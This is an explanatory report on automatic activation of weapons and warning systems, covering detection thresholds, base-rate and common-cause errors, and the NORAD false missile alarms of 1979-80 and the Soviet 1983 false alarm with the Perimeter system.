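# Automatic activation of weapons and the risk of misinterpretation and technical failure

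## What automatic activation is and how it goes wrong

In automatic activation, a machine triggers an alert, a weapon or a defence in response to its sensor readings, without a human decision. Examples include a ship's gun that opens fire on an incoming missile by itself and a siren that sounds because a computer has calculated where a rocket will land. The practice dates from the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the Mark 56, the first automatic air defence system according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). The institute counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for policy on autonomy in weapons, put the figure at about 40 armed forces when speaking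 to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He was probably using a narrower definition; lawyers and diplomats still dispute what counts as an "autonomous weapon".

### From sensor to release

The chain has the same five steps whatever weapon it activates. A sensor collects a signal. A radar, for instance, sends out radio pulses and picks up their reflections, along with noise from its own electronics, the weather and the sea. Because of this noise, the computer counts a return as a detection only if it exceeds a set strength. The computer then joins successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. The track is already an inference, and if the software joins echoes from two different aircraft, the track describes an object that does not exist.

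Classification comes next, and in air defence it is fairly crude. SIPRI found that most systems identify threats by trajectory and velocity. Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that many warships carry as a last defence, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving, but not what it is. Some larger systems add IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. IFF can only confirm friends, since an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner, or a friend whose equipment has broken. Crews therefore also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system and mark out zones where it may safely fire.

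A decision rule then determines which objects to engage and in what order. Close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, calculates where a rocket will land and whether that place is worth defending with an interceptor. The last step is weapon release. Each step treats the previous step's output as correct, so a bad track at the start can produce a well-formed order to fire.

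### Where a person can stand

A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it in time. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) adds a third category, with the human "out of the loop", in which the operator can neither supervise the weapon nor intervene.

All three arrangements exist. The American C-RAM gun, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, tracks incoming rounds automatically and blocks off a sector around any friendly aircraft, but an operator has to confirm each target and press a button. Phalanx probably runs with a human on the loop as standard, although SIPRI assumed this because navies publish so little. The Harpy, a munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into the first one it finds, can stay airborne for more than two and a half hours, and its operators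 may be unable to recall it.

How useful a person on the loop is depends on how much time they have to intervene. Scharre judges a system by the damage it could do between when it starts to fail and when someone corrects it. He gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger only "the illusion of control". The same is true for the operator of a gun that finishes its burst before they have understood the screen.

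People also make decisions earlier, when they write the system's rules and when a commander switches it on. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) point to Israel's public warning service, where a radar detection can set off an alert within seconds with no human in between. They think it is a useful model because the Israelis wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

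The degree of human control can also change during a fight. General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is developing, said in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated.

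### Why armed forces automate

Early in 2024 a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement then attacking Red Sea shipping, came within about 1.6 kilometres of the destroyer USS Gravely before Phalanx engaged it. The National (2024) put the missile's speed at roughly 300 metres per second, which would have left an operator about five seconds to read a screen and respond. According to SIPRI, even Rapier, once Britain's main air defence missile, needed six seconds from detection to launch.

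More distant threats leave more time to respond, but seldom much. The crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Warning of a nuclear attack leaves minutes to respond.

The number of incoming targets also creates pressure to automate. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, far more than one person could follow. Horowitz told Schneider that a Phalanx operator can hand the gun over to its algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. Scharre, who mostly argues for keeping people in the decision, accepts automation for saturation attacks, in which an enemy fires more than the defenders can handle. He compares these attacks to speed chess, where a human partner with 30 to 60 seconds a move adds nothing to a chess program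 and may introduce errors.

Crews also do not always perform well. TWZ, a defence news site, reported that inexperienced sailors and system breakdowns hampered the operations rooms of American warships even in peaceful waters. The sailors' inexperience is an argument for automation, but the breakdowns are an argument for caution, because automation also relies on machines that can break down.

### Misinterpretation and technical failure

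Suppose a coastal battery's computer classifies anything flying low and fast towards the harbour as a missile. An ambulance jet hurries towards the airstrip behind the harbour, and the battery fires. This is a misinterpretation, because the radar measured correctly and the software ran as intended, but the conclusion was wrong. Now suppose a faulty chip in the same battery multiplies speeds by thirty, so that a ferry travelling at 10 metres per second is recorded at 300. This is a technical failure, because the hardware did not work as designed.

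Technical failure and misinterpretation need different fixes. A self-test can find the bad chip, and a technician can replace it. The battery that shot at the ambulance jet would pass every self-test, and only someone who had anticipated ambulance jets could have fixed it beforehand.

Real incidents do not always fit a single category. Scharre recounts how eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He classifies this as an unexpected interaction with the environment, but it was also a software error, triggered by crossing the line. Such errors are hard to eliminate. By the figures he cites, ordinary industrial software has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so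 even the lowest of these rates would leave at least 2,000 errors.

Misinterpretation is likely when a system is brittle, meaning that it performs well in expected conditions but fails badly when they change slightly. The speed limits in Phalanx are a simple example. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, and it doesn't respond to anything slower or faster until a person adjusts the limits. Brittleness is a worse problem in war than in a factory because an opponent can change the conditions deliberately. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the history of military automation, repeats a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas that fire-control software has to contain assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle.

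### Missed attacks and false alarms

Someone has to set the threshold, which is how strong a signal must be before the system reacts. A low threshold lets the system detect faint targets but also makes it mistake a lot of noise for targets. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (reports of an attack or a target where there is none) but causes the system to miss more real targets.

Cassady (2019), in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*, calculates the trade-off between detection and false alarms for a radar with a fairly weak signal. One setting detects 80 per cent of targets but gives a false alarm in 35 per cent of cases where no target is present. A stricter setting reduces false alarms to 8 per cent, but detection falls to 50 per cent. No setting gives both high detection and few false alarms, because changing the threshold reduces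 one type of error by increasing the other. But raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 2 to 3 increases detection from 63 to 94 per cent of targets, with 80 per cent of alarms correct in both cases.

Where to put the threshold depends on the harm each error would cause. A false alarm that triggers a siren sends people to a shelter, while one that launches an interceptor may kill an aircrew. Missing an attack can also kill people. In January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning and that the defenders did not fire.

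### When the target is rare

Cassady's examples assume that a target is present half the time. In peacetime almost everything on an air defence radar is harmless, and this changes the meaning of an alarm completely. The quantity that matters is the base rate, the share of hostile tracks among all the tracks that the system examines. Write $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the chance that a hostile track sets off an alarm, and $f$ for the chance that a harmless one does. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, then gives the chance that an alarm is right:

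$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Take a system that detects 99 per cent of hostile tracks and has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent, and let 1 track in 100,000 be hostile:

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0098$$

Only about 1 per cent of the alarms from this very accurate system are correct, because hostile tracks are so rare. Out of ten million tracks, 100 are hostile, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm for one in a thousand of the 9,999,900 harmless tracks, or about 10,000 in total.

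The usual mistake, the base-rate fallacy, is to assume that an alarm from a "99 per cent accurate" system is 99 per cent likely to be right. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) describes the same mistake in the search for extraterrestrial signals, using the same base rate and false-alarm rate. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in computer security in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that people in the field still have no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be. For half of the radar's alarms to be right, the formula shows that $f$ would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change the share of alarms that are right.

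War raises the proportion of tracks that are hostile. During a raid in which one track in ten is hostile, the same equipment with the same settings gives alarms that are right 99 per cent of the time, so General Guetlein's plan to automate more as the threat grows makes some sense. But somebody must first know that a raid is under way, and inferring this from the same alarms would be circular, because trusting them that much already assumes a raid.

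### Checks that fail together

The natural remedy is a second check. Cassady shows how to calculate its effect by using the result of the first check as the starting estimate for the second. If the second check has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. About 91 per cent of the alarms that pass both checks are therefore true. A third independent check would leave practically no doubt.

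Using several checks guards against failure only to the extent that the checks are independent. A common cause is a single fault that makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Scharre, who uses the engineers' term "common-mode failure", gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. The plant had mains power, backup generators and a flood wall, but one earthquake cut the mains and raised a wave that topped the wall and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. In a weapon system, the common cause might be a fault in a radar that feeds both checks, or a wrong assumption that two programming teams both made.

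Suppose that some of the first check's false alarms come from a fault that fools the second check as well. For ten million tracks, the sum comes out like this:

| False alarms with a shared cause | True alarms after two checks | False alarms after two checks | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 110 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 98 | about 1,010 | 9% |
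| All | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

The second check loses half its value if a shared fault causes even one false alarm in a hundred, and it adds nothing if the fault causes all of them. More checks of the same kind do not help either. When the shared fault causes one false alarm in ten, adding a third check subject to the same fault leaves the figure at 9 per cent.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) reaches a related result for systems that screen whole populations for suspects. In its example, an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each of 1,000 indicators. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but a rule that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. These figures assume that the indicators are independent. Correlated indicators provide less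 evidence than the same number of independent ones, so a long list of agreeing signs may be much weaker evidence than it looks.

A human operator is also a check, and the same question applies. An operator who can radio the pilot brings new evidence, but one who looks at the same track on the same screen adds very little. That operator may add even less because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers for the US Army, whom Scharre quotes, described it as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Automation bias moves the operator down the rows of the table, because the operator repeats the machine's mistakes and a system designed with two checks effectively has only one.

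### The argument against and the argument for

The main argument against automatic activation is about how much damage it could do in the worst case. Scharre grants that a machine may well make fewer mistakes in war than people do. But thousands of soldiers will hardly ever misjudge the same thing in the same way at the same moment, whereas a flaw in one weapon's software is likely to be in every weapon of that type. With nobody to stop them, all of these weapons could go on hitting the wrong targets until they ran out of ammunition. An enemy who discovered the flaw could trigger it deliberately. On this view, a person in the loop is worth having even if they prevent few first errors, because they can stop the weapon from repeating them.

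The main argument for automatic activation is that a human decision is often worse or impossible. Nobody can deliberate for five seconds about a missile that is five seconds away, so a ship that needs approval for every shot will be hit. Even when there is time, the person may be exhausted, badly trained or wrong, and SIPRI concludes that human supervision is "no intrinsic guarantee of reliable use". Horowitz told Schneider that he would prefer a system that is better at hitting a specific target to an 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette, provided that a human being remains responsible and accountable for the use of force.

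## False missile warnings in the United States, 1979 and 1980

American command posts received four computer reports of large Soviet missile attacks between November 1979 and June 1980, and all four were false. Ten fighters took off in response to the November report, and bomber crews started their engines twice in June. The reports all came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers combined data from warning satellites and radars, and it sent the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

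### Sensors, command posts and conferences

The satellites looked for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, while the radars tracked the missile in flight. Something that causes a false reading on an infrared camera will seldom cause one on a radar, so each could be used to check the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the June alarms, called this pairing a fundamental feature of the design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the computer scientist Borning put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes and noted that radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would detect it about halfway through. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner and might destroy the command posts.

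For this reason, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data both directly to all four posts and through NORAD's computers. An officer at SAC would therefore see a submarine attack on two displays, one fed directly and one fed by NORAD. The other radars, including those watching for intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD.

When a reading looked odd, the posts held a conference call. These calls had three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever held one.

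Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. There were no real attacks. Many of the alarms came from the satellites, whose low detection threshold meant they also picked up heat sources other than missiles, both in the atmosphere and on the ground. Faulty equipment was a rarer cause. NORAD officials thought a computer or communications device produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

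Only four cases led to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts a fifth on 6 June 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note from that day, says officers handled the alarm without convening one.

Two of the four false warnings were misinterpretations of real objects, while those of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 occurred with no object present. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It had detected part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes the warning. William Odom, whom the Pentagon had put on the call about it, sent this account a few hours later to his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski,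 President Carter's national security adviser. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The "fan" of places where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack. On the morning of 9 November the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display, and the system automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a secret account of what followed, written for President Carter by the defence secretary, Harold Brown.

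The display at NORAD showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and staff could not tell from it that the attack was false. In 2020 the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published documents that put the number on the screens at 1,400, perhaps because that figure includes missiles launched from land. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

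Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that their direct data did not match the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had seen no launches and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's own staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. According to Brown, the conference determined in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to formally assess that no attack was under way.

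By then, ten fighters had taken off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president on board. Brown conceded that the procedures for launching these aircraft needed review.

Accounts disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews on the Great Plains receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any nuclear force. The missile crews may well have heard the warning without receiving such an order, but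 the report about the bomber crews is harder to reconcile with Brown's statement and may confuse this event with one the following June. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his account was secret, written within two weeks of the event, and concerned orders that other officials could check.

Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the false attack appeared at several command posts and so did not seem to be a local glitch. This was part of the reason it looked convincing. But the agreement between the posts was no evidence that the attack was real, because they were all showing the output of the same computer system, a textbook common cause. The direct feeds from the sensors were useful because they bypassed that system.

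After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure behind the alarm and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and Borning also attributes the alarm to a test tape and human error, but nobody ever established this.

Brown had told Carter in November that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data got into the live system twice more in March 1980. On 5 March, a computer at a new radar site took a simulated target for a real one. The next day, a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data out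 as real. Everybody spotted the second error at once because they had received 72 hours' notice of the test. No forces reacted to either error.

The more thorough remedy was a separate test facility, which began operating in Colorado Springs in September 1980. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm but did not receive one for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

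### The failed chip of June 1980

The June fault was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's conclusions. After the main computers analysed the sensor data, a minicomputer put the results into messages for the other command posts. It sent messages continuously, even when there was nothing to report, to check that the lines were open. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including the fields for the number of missiles, which contained only zeros in peacetime.

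A 46-cent integrated circuit in the minicomputer, a type 74175, began replacing some of the zeros with twos. A count of 000 became 002 or 200, so the display at the other end showed 2 or 200 missiles.

An error check could have caught the changed digits. In the simplest version, the sender adds up the digits of a message and attaches the total, and the receiver adds them up again and rejects the message if the totals differ. If 000 were sent with the total 0 and arrived as 200, the receiver would reject it. NORAD's filler messages had no such check, although the technique was standard. The check would fail, however, if the sender calculated the total after the chip had changed the digits.

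The twos appeared in random spaces in messages to random command posts, so different posts saw different numbers. NORAD's own display got its data by another route and never showed false missiles. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

The first failure came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody alerted any forces, and NORAD began to investigate. The next failure began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The timings below come mostly from Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

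| Time since first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles |
| 18 seconds | The count rises, soon reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
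| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Borning says the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, but that may be the length of the conference alone. Brown's figure of half an hour is more credible because *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD officer's chronology, gives roughly the same duration.

The officers doubted the warning from the start. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The sensors' direct displays were empty, the numbers changed in no sensible order, and the posts disagreed with one another, which helped the officers recognize the error. In November the false data had entered the system before it sent them to the posts, so everyone saw the same plausible attack. This time the chip corrupted each post's messages separately and produced nonsense.

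Strategic Air Command's B-52 crews, about 100 of them by Borning's count, started their engines anyway. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. The officer gave the order but had no discretion under this rule, so the response was very close to automatic activation. Hart and Goldwater defended the rule on the grounds that bombers need every available minute to escape an attack and that starting their engines does not commit anyone to war.

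Another rule, which required Pacific Command in Hawaii to prepare its airborne command post for flight whenever a threat assessment conference was called, worked less well. The Pentagon's duty officer called the conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's command aircraft only taxied into position.

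To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration and waited for the error to recur. It did on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. Engineers had added software to trap this error, but it failed to stop the messages, and the bomber crews started their engines again. SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. Within about another week, investigators had identified the chip as the most likely cause, though they were never completely certain. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

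NORAD also changed the design of its messages, because a new chip alone would have left them as vulnerable as before. Filler messages now reported only the state of the line and no longer contained spaces for missile counts. Engineers added error checks and programs that followed each message from input to transmission. NORAD's staff got a display of the messages they were sending, with an alarm for any outgoing attack message. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before deciding whether to alert the bombers.

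### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, heard it from Brzezinski and published it in his memoirs in 1996. In his account, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and he asked for confirmation. Odom called back with a figure of 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

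The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 when it published its documents in 2012. That date fits Gates's explanation, since he blamed military exercise tapes. The hour of the call fits 3 June 1980 better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Odom also followed the conference call that night, which he called "eerie", according to the Archive's later publication.

The missile counts are also weak evidence for June. Brown's November memorandum mentions over 200 submarine missiles, which is close to Gates's first figure, but neither that number nor 1,400 matches 2,200. In June the screens showed 200, 220 and 2,020, because the broken chip produced numbers made of twos and zeros, like 2,200. The declassified records do not resolve the question, and Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two nights, or even three, since Odom's own four o'clock call was in October.

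### The argument over launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor reports, before any enemy warhead has landed. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. Launch on warning appealed to planners because missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. If the country under attack launched its missiles before the warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command also saw a benefit in keeping the option open, because the Soviet Union could never be sure that the United States would not use it.

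Borning argued that no computer system was reliable enough to justify such a policy. His argument rests more on situations that designers do not foresee than on broken chips. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. All the equipment worked, but nobody had thought of the moon when specifying what the system should do. Designers normally discover such omissions by running a system for a long time in real conditions. They cannot test a warning system this way in a nuclear war, and the American and Soviet systems had never operated with both sides on high alert.

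Borning also thought that a crisis would weaken the human check, because officers who readily blame a computer fault in quiet times would be much less ready to do so during a confrontation. He cites a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American headquarters received four alarming reports at once. Unidentified jets reported over Turkey were swans, a reported hundred Soviet fighters over Syria were escorting the country's president, a British bomber said to have been shot down had broken down, and a Soviet fleet on the move was on exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan.

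Advocates of launch on warning would probably have activated it only in a crisis. Borning objected that this would turn on a doubtful system when caution was most needed. The earlier base-rate calculation gives the policy some support, but it assumes a constant false-alarm rate, and Borning expected that rate to rise as alerts on each side provoked alerts on the other. He regarded the two countries' forces as a single, tightly coupled system. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June, but they would not rule out that another false alarm could start a chain reaction.

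The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a more cautious version, for use only if American submarines became vulnerable. About 50 missiles would take off unarmed when several infrared satellites reported a massive attack, and a coded signal would arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that the chance of random noise producing a valid code was negligible. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it addressed the wrong risk, because the plan dropped the radar check and Soviet commanders who saw 50 missiles coming could not know they were unarmed.

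The counterargument to Borning is that the existing system worked. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June, and that "the total system worked properly" because people correctly identified the machines' errors. Brown wrote much the same about November. A later defender of land-based missiles, writing in Warrior Maven, calls the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and points out that no alarm ever led to a missile attack conference. Borning agreed that war had not been close, and credited human judgement and procedures that left time for it. He saw this as a reason to preserve that time, which launch on warning would use up.

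The record supports the defenders' account of what happened but is weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis. All the large false alarms came in peacetime, and working sensors contradicted them. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, asked what officers would have done if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had dismissed the June data, and wondered whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began with stray errors. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a true one.

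Some officials inside the White House shared Borning's preference. A few days after the June alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to invest in forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Odom compared the existing war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun.

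### If the response had been automatic

Whether an automatic system would have launched missiles in these incidents depends on which signal triggered it. If NORAD's processed warning alone had been enough, the United States would have launched on 9 November 1979. The six-second display on 28 May 1980 and the alarms of 3 and 6 June would also have triggered a launch. In each case, Soviet radars would have tracked real American missiles, and Soviet commanders would have had good reason to fire back.

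An automatic system that also required a matching report direct from the sensors would not have fired on any of the four occasions. A system relying on Garwin's satellites would not have fired either, as they detected nothing in November 1979 or June 1980, although the Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from satellites. The officers recognized the warnings as false largely because they could check them against independent evidence, and a machine could have made the same comparison.

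An automatic system that relied on the sensors would have had difficulty recognizing the two smaller alarms as false. On 3 October 1979 the radar itself reported a missile, and on 15 March 1980 the missiles were real but were not an attack. Programming the system to ignore small numbers of missiles would have prevented a response to both alarms, but the system would also have ignored a real attack that began with one or two submarine missiles aimed at the command posts.

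Waiting for radar confirmation would have avoided some of these errors, but it takes time. Radars would confirm an attack by intercontinental missiles with about 15 minutes left, which is enough for a person to look at the evidence too, so an automatic launch would gain little. Submarine-launched missiles leave far less time, so they create the greatest pressure to launch automatically or on a single kind of sensor.

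## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Perimeter launch system

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched five missiles at the Soviet Union. Its data came from a single satellite, whose sensors had probably picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Soviet engineers were meanwhile preparing Perimeter, a system for delivering the order to retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Perimeter could operate only after the leaders had given a "preliminary command", which they would normally have given in response to a warning like the one Petrov received.

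The evidence on both subjects is thin. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, found almost no documents on Soviet warning accidents. His working paper, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), relies mostly on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews.

### How the satellites looked for launches

Radars on Soviet territory could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes of warning. The Soviet Union built a set of satellites called Oko ("eye") to double that time by detecting missiles soon after launch.

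American warning satellites look down on the Earth's surface, but Oko's satellites watched the American missile fields from the side, at the edge of the Earth, so that a rocket would show up against black space once it had climbed five or ten miles. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, this angle also reduced the sunlight reaching the satellites from clouds or snow, because the reflected light had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere that absorbed much of it. To get this view, the satellites flew on elongated orbits that took them nearly a tenth of the way to the Moon.

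Oko went on combat duty in 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes it as not fully ready. In his history of the warning system, Podvig records repeated faults in the spacecraft and software. By mid-August 1983, the programme had lost both satellites launched that year.

Forden and colleagues reconstructed the geometry of the September alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. At the moment of the alarm, a straight line from the satellite through the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have led to the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment they can act as mirrors, and high clouds have little air above them to absorb the reflection. The designers had chosen the viewing angle to suppress sunlight, but in this case it made the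 sunlight much brighter.

Forden and his co-authors acknowledge that the clouds over Montana are a guess. A Soviet commission reportedly also found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting conditions, but the only source for this finding is a memoir by General Yuri Votintsev. If both explanations are right, the alarm was mainly a misinterpretation, because the programmers had not allowed for this alignment. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, because the sun could not cause a mirror reflection at both angles at once.

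### What Petrov reported

Petrov had good reason to doubt the computer, since he spent most of his working time adjusting its software. The computer reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack. His crew checked the equipment and programs and found no fault. They also looked at the satellite picture, which did not confirm a launch.

Petrov later explained that he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a year of high tension, and that he knew the new system could give false alarms. His best-known reason was the number of missiles: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." This was sensible, but it depended on luck, because sunlight could have produced more false reports. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the glint had caused hundreds of them. Physics Today's *Nuclear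 false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing unusual, but they could not have detected real missiles until minutes later, so at first their blank screens were no evidence either way.

Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert on, and a joint article by Forden, Podvig and Theodore Postol says he took no action. But the article also mentions that the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military, seems to have telephoned him for more information, which would make little sense if he had kept the alarm to himself. Podvig has since concluded that the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov then reported it as false. This version is more convincing, though it relies heavily on an interview Petrov gave more than 22 years later. The date is also not entirely certain, since one semi-official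 Russian history puts the incident in July.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig counts at least three levels of command above Petrov: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. He argues that the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command, which removed the block that physically prevented Soviet missile forces from carrying out a launch order in peacetime. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union had decided against launch on warning, partly because its radars gave too little time.

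*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, lists a "launch-on-warning strike" among the main Soviet options. This conflicts with Podvig's current description of the Soviet alternative to riding out an attack as "launch under attack", which means firing after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still arriving. The conflict may be a matter of translation.

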